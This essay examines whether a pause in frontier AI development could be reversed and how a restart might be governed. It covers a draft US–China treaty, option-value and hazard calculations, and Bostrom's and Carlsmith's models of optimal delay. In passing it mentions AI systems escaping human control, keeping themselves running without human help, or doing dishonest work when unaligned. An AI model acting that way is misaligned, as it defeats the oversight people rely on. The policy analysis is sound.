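# Whether a pause in AI development could be reversed, and how a restart might be governed

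## What a pause and a restart would involve

In a pause in AI development, developers stop raising the capability of frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time, including those that companies use only internally. Existing systems may stay in use during a pause. In a slowdown, or pacing, frontier capability rises more slowly. In a restart, developers resume raising frontier capability after a pause, either all at once or in stages. Most proposed limits on AI development are meant to end eventually, as Finke observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), because a lasting ban would forgo what better systems could offer. The usual plan is therefore to stop scaling, let research on making AI safe catch up, and then resume scaling.

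### What stops and what continues

AI companies divide their compute (chips, data centres and the electricity that runs them) among three uses: running finished models for customers (inference), capability research and safety research. Capability research means training stronger models and experimenting with better methods. Safety research means working to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, studying their internal workings and testing them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of this division, in which a company at full speed gives half its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers. A pause cuts the capability share to zero, but where the freed half goes is a separate decision. Safety research rises to 55 percent if it receives all the freed compute, and falls to zero if customers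 get all the company's compute. An outsider who knows only that training has stopped cannot tell which of these has happened.

Proposals for a pause mostly target training rather than use, because training is much easier to detect. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips in AI data centres) to train, while a single cluster of a few GPUs is enough to run it. Inspectors can watch a limited number of very large sites more easily than every small cluster that might run a copied model. However, the line between training and use has become less clear, because "reasoning" models become more capable when they run for longer on a problem, and a model good enough to do AI research could find better methods through inference alone. A pause that leaves use unrestricted would therefore prevent capability gains only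 while existing models are not good enough to do such research.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have drafted a full treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for a coalition led by the United States and China. Like Barnett, they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that wants to halt the race to superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). The coalition would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP (arithmetic operations), approve and monitor runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. The near-frontier models of 2025 exceeded the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about $5 \times 10^{24}$. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which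 together were worth about 500,000 dollars in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. People could still use existing models, developers could still build narrow applications such as self-driving cars, and factories could still make chips, provided the authorities track where the chips go.

A cap on compute does not by itself stop capability from rising, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after five years of research, a developer capped at $10^{24}$ FLOP could match a capability that had earlier required about $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. They would therefore also restrict research into more capable general methods, and they think this is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary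 skills. Such a restriction could also limit safety research. Nora Belrose, who argued against pausing in 2023, expected that governments would want to approve safety projects in advance in case the results also raised capability.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the open letter that made the idea famous, called for far less. It urged laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the proposal did not apply to AI research in general or to products already on the market, and suggested a compute threshold as one possible test.

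### Three meanings of "reversible"

People who disagree about whether a pause is reversible may mean different things by the word. In the plainest sense, a pause is reversible if somebody can lift it. A company that pauses on its own can simply resume. An international pause needs a condition for ending it and a body that can judge whether the condition is met. The conditions proposed so far are loose. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* requires both broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably and strong public buy-in. Scher and colleagues suggest, among other conditions, that alignment research (the work of making AI pursue intended goals) should have a years-long record of solving its problems. Neither text specifies how much consensus or how many years would be enough.

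Lifting a pause may still not restore the situation that existed before it. Chips can pile up during the halt, creating an overhang of unused compute or methods that allows a sudden jump in capability at the restart. Rivals who never paused will have moved closer. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* adds that a slowdown can also use up political will. But the new starting point need not be worse. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples every year, so a development path that would have taken half of a company's compute takes only an eighth if the company waits a year. The company could use the difference for safety. But a company in a race might not keep to the old path when it has four times the compute.

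Governments might not be able to pause AI development a second time, whether after a restart or after a long period in which existing AI has spread through the economy. Barnett lists fifteen developments that could remove the option, and classes five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible. The reversible ones are mostly political, such as the lobbying power of AI companies or the refusal of states to admit inspectors. He classes society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. The five he considers almost impossible to reverse are continued progress in algorithms, the arrival of a new and more efficient way of building AI, the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can keep itself running without human help.

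The reason is that ordinary training leaves many copies of a model spread across many chips, a leading open model fits in about a terabyte, and nobody has a method for proving to a rival state that every copy is gone. Once such a model exists, a government that wants restraint must police its use on small clusters as well as large ones. Barnett's classes are his own judgements, and he concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return lie. The argument about copies is the strongest part of the paper because it doesn't require a forecast of how fast AI will improve. It also implies that whether a second pause is possible depends heavily on what developers train after the first one.

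Bostrom (2026) suggests in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another one later, when it would help.

### State hazard and step hazard

For most of these writers, the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. State hazard is the chance of catastrophe per month from the existence of systems of a given capability, and it builds up over time. Step hazard is the chance of catastrophe from advancing to a more capable system, and it builds up with progress, whether quick or slow. The distinction appears to go back to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* illustrates state risk with asteroids. Without a defence, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029 because there is more time for it to happen.

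Small monthly hazards add up. If the hazard is 0.01 a month, twelve months give a cumulative hazard of $12 \times 0.01 = 0.12$, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is

$$1 - e^{-0.12} \approx 0.113,$$

or about 11 percent. It comes out slightly below 12 because a catastrophe in March leaves nothing for September to destroy. The same hazard over five years gives about 45 percent. The figure of 1 percent is no estimate of the danger from present systems. Gan takes it from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, which offers it as an example of the most existential risk that a regulator should let one company run per month.

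During a pause, the risk from taking new development steps (the step hazard) stops, but the risk that accumulates over time (the state hazard) continues. A slowdown spreads the same steps over more months, which adds state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged. By this accounting, delay alone increases the total risk, so the case for delay depends on what people learn in the meantime.

Some invented numbers make the trade visible. Suppose the next advance carries a cumulative step hazard of 0.5.

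- A developer who takes the step at once runs a 39 percent chance of catastrophe.
- A developer who waits a year at 1 percent a month and learns nothing faces a total of 0.62, which is a 46 percent chance.
- If safety research halves the step hazard during that year, the total is 0.12 + 0.25 = 0.37, and the chance falls to 31 percent.

The year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the step hazard by more than 0.12. This calculation slightly understates the benefit of waiting because it omits the state hazard of the stronger system after the advance, which the same research would presumably also lower.

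The state hazard of a pause depends on when the pause begins. Barnett would let people keep using today's models because he does not regard them as catastrophically dangerous. On that view, an immediate pause would carry almost no state hazard, even if it lasted a long time. A pause that begins when AI is at the level of top human experts would keep much more dangerous systems in existence for as long as it lasts.

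### From the open letter to the proposals of 2026

The Future of Life Institute published its letter on 22 March 2023 and gathered more than 31,000 signatures. Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the six-month pause writing shared safety protocols, though the institute admitted within days that the wider governance measures it wanted would take longer. Later that year Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing, which Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarised. The organisers could find nobody to defend the simple six-month version. Participants argued instead for a conditional pause just before AI becomes dangerous, a pause until a regulator exists, a total stop, or no pause at all. Matthew Barnett (not the Peter Barnett of *The Closing Window*) warned that a temporary pause might last indefinitely. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues followed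 in 2025. Much more detailed proposals appeared in 2026, including AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled "Plan A" in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence to 2040. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, also argued for pacing that year. Gan reports his argument that slower capability gains could allow a year or two for safety research and testing.

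### Three positions

The first camp wants to stop early, before anyone trains a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will acquire dangerous capabilities, so a limit set just below the level thought to be dangerous may be too high. They also expect tracking to get harder as chips spread. They would prepare for a halt lasting decades. They think five years might cut the risk substantially but might also be too short.

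Others would pause later, when AI has reached roughly the level of human experts. Bostrom sums up his version as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Once developers have a system ready to become AGI (artificial general intelligence, broadly human-level across cognitive tasks), safety researchers can study that system and use its help. He supposes that safety work would then advance very rapidly for weeks to months and fast for about a year, followed by a long period of slowing progress. For many settings of his model, the best pause at that point lasts months or a few years. He assumes the initial burst rather than deriving it from data. He also counts only the interests of people now alive, which pushes his answer towards haste because 170,000 of them die every day from disease, ageing and other causes that superintelligence might remedy.

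The last position is against pausing, because a pause may not end or may do harm while it lasts. Belrose predicted that the least safety-conscious researchers would move to laboratories in countries outside the pause, and that the decision to lift it would become a culture-war issue with little connection to the state of safety research. Matthew Barnett pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent. Bostrom, who does not oppose every pause, also warned that one could backfire if a brief moratorium became a de facto ban.

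David Manheim, who argued for a regulatory pause in 2023, came away from that debate convinced that the two sides differ mainly in their predictions and much less in their values. The predictions that matter most concern these questions:

- Can developers or governments recognise a dangerous system before somebody has trained it? If they cannot, a pause timed for the last safe moment may miss it.
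- Does safety research go much faster with stronger models to study, or would years of work on weaker ones do nearly as well?
- How much do compute and rival programmes grow during the halt, and can an agreement hold them back?
- Would those in charge of a pause end it once its purpose is met?
- If they instead let AI develop and spread for another decade, would anyone still be able to stop it?

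## The case for stopping early

The argument for stopping before anyone trains a dangerous system is that governments could reverse an unnecessary halt, losing only some years of benefits, but nobody would get a second attempt after people lost control to a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues divide the risks of AI by whether humanity could recover. They think it could probably survive economic upheaval, AI-assisted wars, new biological weapons and extreme concentrations of power, terrible as these would be. If people built a system able to disempower humanity permanently, they could not correct the error.

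One can accept the argument without thinking that catastrophe is likely. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at the main AI conferences, in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These answers are opinions, and people who are good at building AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects. But the argument requires only a risk that nobody can rule out. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly.

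### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists call the advantage of waiting in such cases option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, worked out the argument in 1974 for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Building destroys the wilderness for good, while waiting leaves both choices available. If the owner will learn something in the meantime about which choice is better, waiting is worth more than a comparison of average outcomes suggests, and its value rises with how much the owner learns.

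An invented example gives a sense of the sizes. Suppose a government must decide whether to allow superintelligence now.

- With probability 0.7, existing safety methods are good enough and development gains 100. This number stands for everything that a safe superintelligence would provide.
- With probability 0.3, they are not good enough and development loses 200. This stands for the human future that people forfeit when they lose control.
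- Zero stands for the world as it is, with today's AI and no superintelligence.

Developing now is worth

$$0.7 \times 100 - 0.3 \times 200 = 10,$$

so a government that had to choose once and for all would go ahead.

Now suppose it can wait, at the cost of a tenth of the gain. The lost tenth stands for the people who die during the delay of diseases that better AI might have cured, for lost income, and for the chance that a pandemic or a nuclear war comes first. If safety research reveals during the wait which case holds, the government develops in the good case and otherwise stays at zero. Waiting is then worth

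$$0.7 \times 90 + 0.3 \times 0 = 63.$$

All of the advantage of waiting comes from learning, because if research reveals nothing and the government develops anyway, waiting is worth $0.7 \times 90 - 0.3 \times 200 = 3$, which is less than 10.

Critics of a pause fear that nobody would ever lift it. In the example, a permanent pause is worth zero. If the pause becomes permanent with probability $q$, waiting with full learning is worth $63(1-q)$, which is better than developing now as long as $q$ is below about 84 percent.

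That tolerance for a permanent pause shrinks quickly if the research can give a wrong answer. Suppose it ends in a verdict of safe or unsafe that is right 80 percent of the time in either case. Waiting is then worth about 38, and it remains the better choice until the chance of a permanent pause passes 74 percent. If the verdict is right 60 percent of the time, waiting is worth about 14 and the limit drops to 28 percent.

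The limit depends just as much on the odds of catastrophe. If the chance of loss is 10 percent instead of 30, developing now is worth 70 and waiting with full learning is worth 81, so a 14 percent chance of a permanent pause is enough to cancel the advantage of waiting. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of its draft treaty assumes that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Even if the chance of catastrophe were one half, developing now would be worth −50, and a pause that never ended would be better. People who disagree about the danger of an endless pause may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous AI is.

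The example also leaves out that research can improve the odds as well as reveal them, which makes waiting more valuable. But zero is guaranteed only if nobody else builds a superintelligence during the wait, and the risk that someone will makes waiting less valuable.

In a 2026 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, calculates how much a delay would have to reduce AI risk to be worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, an average risk of 0.75 percent. For the risk that something other than AI destroys civilisation, he uses 0.1 percent a year. He assumes that safe superintelligence would remove both risks entirely, which favours the case against waiting. Another year of delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage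 point, depending on whether one counts the survival of civilisation or the lives of people now alive. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve that for some years, though maybe not for decades. He presents this as an intuition, and nobody has measured how fast research lowers the risk. But the required reduction is small enough that a few years of delay looks worthwhile for anyone who already thinks the danger is substantial.

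### Why stop before the danger is visible

The treaty's drafters argue against waiting for clearer signs of danger, because a halt on training is sufficient only while no existing model is dangerous. Once one is, as Barnett also argues, governments would have to police the use of models too, with far more invasive controls. States probably had no large secret data centres in 2025, but they may build them once they see what is at stake.

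This argument holds only for a limited time. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously good enough at research to bring superintelligence much closer through everyday use. They expected their plan to work if governments adopted it soon and warned that delay could undermine it. A government that takes up the draft later would have to make the same assessment of the models available then.

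In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the campaign group PauseAI defends an immediate halt with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's rule that someone facing an uncertain deadline should do what would be best if the deadline were the earliest possible one. PauseAI adds that a treaty could take many years to negotiate, so a movement that waits for clear danger would begin too late. The rule is sensible when acting early sacrifices little, but it gives no guidance on how much sacrifice is too much. The option-value calculation is an attempt to answer that question.

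Scher and colleagues consider it an irresponsible gamble to stop later in the hope that stronger AI systems could do safety research themselves, though they concede that this might work if developers were much more careful than they are now. The first human-level systems may be unable to solve the problems that superintelligence raises, and systems that could solve them are more dangerous to build. Researchers would also need either to have aligned these systems already or to get honest work from systems they had failed to align.

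### What the draft treaty would do

The most detailed plan for an early halt is the treaty by Scher and colleagues, which they present as an illustration for negotiators to revise. An executive council would govern it, with the United States and China as its first two members. A technical body under the council would write the detailed rules, and either country could veto them.

The ban on training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP would come too late for the 50 to 100 models that had already passed that level by mid-2025. Companies have released many of these openly, so nobody could recall them. People could keep using them, but developers could not train them further with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP. In the monitored band between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, a developer would disclose its code, data and planned compute before starting. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve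 the run in writing. The developer could use only training methods on an approved list, and the technical body could halt a run that produced worrying capabilities.

The limit of 16 H100 chips for unmonitored clusters follows from these thresholds. At realistic but optimistic efficiency, 16 chips need about a week to perform $10^{22}$ operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to perform $10^{24}$, where the prohibition begins. Countries would have 120 days to bring all larger clusters into declared facilities. The drafters think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100, so the rule would be hardest to enforce near the 16-chip limit.

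Restrictions on research would cover better methods for training general-purpose systems, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. The technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. Work on narrow applications such as drug discovery would remain unrestricted. The technical body could also exempt activities it considers safe, even above the training limit, and the draft lists safety evaluations as an example.

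Under the treaty, safety researchers could study existing models and perhaps some larger ones under supervision. The advantage of waiting comes from learning, so it would matter a great deal how generously those exceptions were granted.

The coalition would check how owners use their chips through inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. It could also repeat an owner's declared computation and compare the results. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would prevent training but still let owners run finished models. If inspectors could not tell what chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

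Secret research is harder to detect than secret data centres. The draft provides for interviews with researchers, records of where former AI developers now work, auditors inside high-risk organisations, and asylum for whistleblowers. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it. But the executive council must make that decision by consensus. As long as the council has only two members, either could block an inspection of its own territory, and the other would have to rely on its intelligence services. The draft also allows "protective actions". If diplomacy and sanctions failed, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities of anyone building superintelligence, and the other members would agree not to retaliate.

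### When the halt would end

The treaty would have unlimited duration, and it contains no clause with criteria for ending the halt. Scher and colleagues discuss the end separately and leave the details open to debate. Besides the years-long record of success in alignment research, they suggest four kinds of condition:

- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems;
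- a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution;
- possibly also progress on unemployment, concentrated power and international instability.

The coalition would loosen the halt by raising the compute limits. The technical body would propose a new limit, and either council member could veto it. In a security emergency, the head of the technical body could change limits alone, but only for thirty days. Review conferences would meet every three years. A restart would need both Washington and Beijing to agree, and the halt would continue by default. The drafters want this to protect against short-term pressure to weaken the rules. It could also prolong the halt after it had served its purpose, which is the risk critics have in mind when they warn of an indefinite pause.

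A country that wanted to restart alone would have to give a year's notice. During that year it would hand over or disable its larger clusters and chip-making equipment. Other countries could still attack its facilities if it later tried to build superintelligence. These terms are much harsher than those of earlier arms treaties, and they might not hold. Scher and colleagues note that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They also admit that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

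The condition about alignment research also has a weakness. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Researchers who work below the training limit would never meet those problems, so even a long record of success would cover only the easier ones. The monitored development project might close part of this gap by raising capability in small steps, but it would have to take the first steps before the evidence was complete.

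The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, signed by tens of thousands of people, demands public support before a restart. The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest do not, so governments could restart without asking their citizens. Requiring public support makes a restart more legitimate but also harder to predict, since the public might refuse superintelligence for reasons unrelated to safety, such as fear of losing work. The signatories could reasonably regard such a refusal as the public's right.

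PauseAI gives two very different conditions for ending a pause. In one passage, it says the pause should last until there is broad technical and democratic consensus that developers know how to build frontier AI safely. In another, it says development should resume once "provably safe" AI is possible. Consensus doesn't require that kind of proof, since engineers agree that modern airliners are safe without a mathematical proof that none will crash.

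Finke describes one research agenda, by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, that aims for mathematical proof of safety. Researchers would extract the algorithms that a neural network has learned, write safety requirements in formal language, and prove that the algorithms meet them. Even a successful proof would cover only the requirements that researchers had managed to write down. In the meantime, PauseAI's softer proposals would relax the standard by letting an authority approve particular training runs, so that researchers could learn from larger systems when they can show that these are safe.

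Carlsmith thinks that very high standards such as formal proof can lead people astray even in an ideal world. His own figures illustrate this. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe has fallen to 1 percent, and ten more years of research would halve it. Waiting would remove half a percentage point of AI risk but, at 0.1 percent a year, expose civilisation to about one percentage point of other risks that safe superintelligence might have prevented. On those numbers, restarting is better, even without formal proof. But waiting is better if superintelligence would remove less than half of the other risks, which Carlsmith regards as possible in its first years.

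### Whether to settle the restart first

Some advocates of stopping would leave all of these questions until afterwards. They compare the situation to a house fire, in which the residents put out the flames before they discuss whether to use the stove again. Their reasons are political as well as practical. People who agree that AI development should stop may disagree about what role AI should eventually have, and a demand for a full restart plan could split them before they achieved anything. These advocates also think that the public should have a say in the decision about restarting, and that most people do not yet know enough about AI to make it.

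The comparison with firefighting is persuasive about urgency, but it fits less well because a negotiated halt would need the consent of rival governments, which may fear that it will never end. They would be giving up something valuable and would want to know how they might get it back. Finke reports that the conditions for ending such an agreement have received little attention, and that some people see the lack of consensus on them as a barrier to signing one. If the end is undefined, opponents can also describe any pause as a permanent ban, and supporters have no agreed text to cite in reply.

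Carlsmith mostly sides with this objection. He expects proposals with a serious plan for resuming development to be more likely to be adopted. He allows that "just shut it all down" is simpler and may appeal to more of the people who would have to campaign for it. He also accepts that a halt with no plan for ending it could still be worth having if further progress were dangerous enough. The two positions are partly compatible, since negotiators could agree at the start on who will decide about the restart and by what vote, and set the scientific standard later, when researchers know more.

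### Carlsmith's account of the difficulties

Carlsmith supports building the ability to stop, and he thinks a few years of restraint would be feasible and worthwhile. His essay is useful because he still takes the practical obstacles seriously.

Carlsmith is less pessimistic than many about the incentives to race. PauseAI describes the race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith instead imagines a country that believes the chance of extinction is 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both hold back. If the rival races, the country has reason to race too. If the rival holds back, racing would raise the danger from 10 to 50 percent, and most governments would think no prize worth that risk. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which mutual racing and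 mutual restraint are both stable and each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. It is no longer a stag hunt if a leader does not believe in the danger, because that leader will race in any case.

Negotiators may find it easier to agree on a halt if it includes no procedure for approving new systems, because such a procedure could expose one country's methods to its rivals. Within one country, a company could submit a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system or training run is acceptably safe) to a regulator that builds no AI and keeps the company's secrets. No such neutral body exists between rival powers. If the United States had to show its methods to an international panel with Chinese members, it would expect those methods to reach any secret Chinese programme. The leading country could share everything and give up its advantage, or the parties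 could leave the approval procedure out of the agreement.

Carlsmith worries most that controls strong enough to work worldwide would concentrate power, especially if they merged AI development into a single project or relied on one country's military dominance. He also thinks advocates of a pause have too readily dismissed the possibility that democracies would lose a lead to authoritarian states. On the concentration of power, Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development is worse, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That comparison supports a halt only if the institutions running the halt remain accountable for as long as it lasts.

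How long a pause must last depends on what people would do with the time. There are few human alignment researchers, and they work slowly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubt that people can solve alignment at their present intelligence, and would first make some people smarter through biology or other means. Carlsmith expects the biological route to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the enhancements and the enhanced people would then have to do the research. Copying human brains into computers could be faster in principle, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it.

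He doubts that a coalition could hold a halt for that long, because improvements in algorithms are hard to detect. He uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, though AI systems that do research could speed it up again. Carlsmith expects controls on compute to hold for at least a few years, and he thinks the first years of additional safety research would be the most valuable anyway. If a coalition can secure only a few years, it also has to decide at what point in AI's development to pause.

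## The case for pausing later, at expert-level AI

Two proposals from 2026 would let AI reach roughly the level of human experts and then hold it there. Bostrom would keep the expert-level systems out of general use during a short pause. Plan A, the *AI 2040* scenario, would use them across the whole economy while the American and Chinese governments prevent the development of anything stronger for years.

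### Bostrom's starting point

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because people can stay safe by declining that game, but would still die of age and disease without superintelligence. A patient with advanced heart disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation the small daily risk of a fatal attack keeps adding up. If surgeons are getting better, the patient may do well to wait a while, though not too long, and Bostrom tries to calculate how long in his paper.

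Bostrom considers only people now alive, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. On an impersonal view, everyone who might live in later centuries also counts, so extinction is by far the greatest loss. He leaves the impersonal calculation for future work, which he admits may never get done.

He assumes that the average person alive today has about 40 years left. After a successful launch of superintelligence, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 percent a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Bostrom calls this conservative because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill 20-year-olds. If the launch kills everyone with probability $x$, it raises life expectancy when

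$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97 percent.

The 97 percent limit comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching at all, so it does not show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable to anyone who is able to wait. It also depends almost entirely on the extra centuries of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average remaining life, the limit would be 33 percent.

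### How long to wait

In the next version of the model, safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction each year, and the decision-maker chooses when to launch. Write $m_0 = 1/40$ for the yearly death rate before launch, $m_1 = 1/1400$ for the rate afterwards, and $r$ for the continuous rate at which research lowers the risk. Bostrom's solution amounts to a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

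$$\frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}.$$

Each year of waiting removes some risk of catastrophe, but about one in 40 people now alive dies that year. At first the reduction in risk outweighs the deaths. As the risk shrinks, the same percentage improvement removes less of it, and eventually waiting does more harm than good.

If research halves the risk every year ($r \approx 0.69$), it is best to launch when the risk reaches 3.4 percent; if research lowers it by 10 percent a year ($r \approx 0.105$), it is best to launch at 18.6 percent. From a starting risk of 20 percent, the best wait is 2.6 years in the fast case and eight months in the slow one. Slow safety progress can therefore shorten the pause and make the launch much more dangerous. Long waits are best when the initial risk is very high and research is slow but still makes a difference.

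Bostrom then adds three refinements. He discounts future years by 3 percent annually, since people may care less about the distant future. He assumes life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now. And he accounts for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. The table shows the best delay when the initial risk is 50 percent, with each row adding one refinement to the row above.

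| Assumptions | Research lowers risk 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With 3% discounting | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| With life twice as good | launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| With caution about risk | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Bostrom concludes that these changes do not overturn the basic result, but that holds only if safety research is fairly productive. The recommended wait stays between three and four years in the right-hand column, but in the 1 percent column it jumps from an immediate launch to 29 years and back.

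### When researchers can study the real system

The argument for pausing late comes from a version of the model in which the speed of safety research changes. Before AGI exists, researchers must work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Bostrom puts numbers on the burst of progress he expects once they can study an AGI-ready system, and on the slowdown that follows. In his main scenarios, the risk falls

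- at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, or 3.6 months;
- at 25 percent a year for the next year;
- at 5 or 10 percent a year for five more years;
- at 2 percent a year after that.

The table below shows the resulting best length of pause, counted from when AGI becomes available. The risk in each column is the risk at the start of the scenario, before any further safety research.

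| When AGI arrives | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years, with risk falling 5% a year until then | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| In 20 years, with risk falling 10% a year until then | no pause | no pause | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

Many of these pauses end exactly when one of Bostrom's assumed stages ends, at 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. He chose the stages to illustrate a pattern, so we can't infer anything about real AI from the precise lengths.

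The first row also shows that, by the model's calculation, the best policy for existing people is to launch AGI when the risk of killing everyone is still about one in four. If AGI were available now with a risk of 50 percent, research would lower the risk to about 35 percent in 3.6 months and 26 percent in 1.3 years. Another five years would lower it only to about 20 percent, while nearly 12 percent of the people now alive would die of ordinary causes.

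If the decision-maker can also speed up the arrival of AGI, building it sooner is often best, because each month of safety research achieves more once the real system exists. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in five years, and research would lower an initial 20 percent risk by 10 percent a year until then. In the model, the best plan is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. If the initial risk is 80 percent, the best launch date is three years after AGI's normal arrival. The "swift to harbor" half of Bostrom's slogan therefore depends on a strong burst of safety progress once AGI exists and an initial risk that is not extreme.

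The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate during it. Near-AGI systems might help people make new bioweapons or set off a major war. If the death rate doubled, the best pause for a 20 percent risk with AGI available now would shrink from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. Medical breakthroughs would lengthen the best pause. If they immediately brought mortality down to the level expected after superintelligence, the best pause for a 50 percent risk would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5 percent. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in mortality is more likely than a sudden fall, because new treatments need clinical trials and time to reach most people.

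### Launching on evidence

The length of a fixed pause does not depend on what researchers learn during it. Bostrom therefore also models a decision-maker who does not know how dangerous the system is and considers seven levels of risk between 1 and 99 percent equally likely. Researchers run a new safety test each time they reduce the system's risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. These tests can identify a very dangerous system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

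Testing improves the expected outcome in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, though it doesn't always make the launch safer. In one scenario, the average pause grows from 1.5 to 3 years and the average risk at launch falls from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, the average pause shrinks from 6.3 to 4.2 years and the risk rises slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, because passed tests justify an earlier launch. Bostrom argues that decision-makers should settle on a rule for responding to evidence rather than a date, and that the tests are worth having only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

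Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause until its lead runs out. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. But he judged in 2026 that nobody could say who was ahead, and that any lead amounted to a few months. That might be long enough for the first burst of safety research, but probably not for a pause of 1.3 years. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, they could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. Longer or broader pauses need governments, and Bostrom lists many ways in which those pauses could backfire. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

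### Objections to the model

Bostrom's choice to count only existing people has drawn the sharpest criticism. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds it strange because Bostrom's earlier work helped make the welfare of future generations a central concern. He also thinks Bostrom can't escape responsibility by calling the results mere calculations, since Bostrom chose to publish this half of the analysis first. A commenter on the online version of the paper argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked humanity's survival for a tiny chance of immortality.

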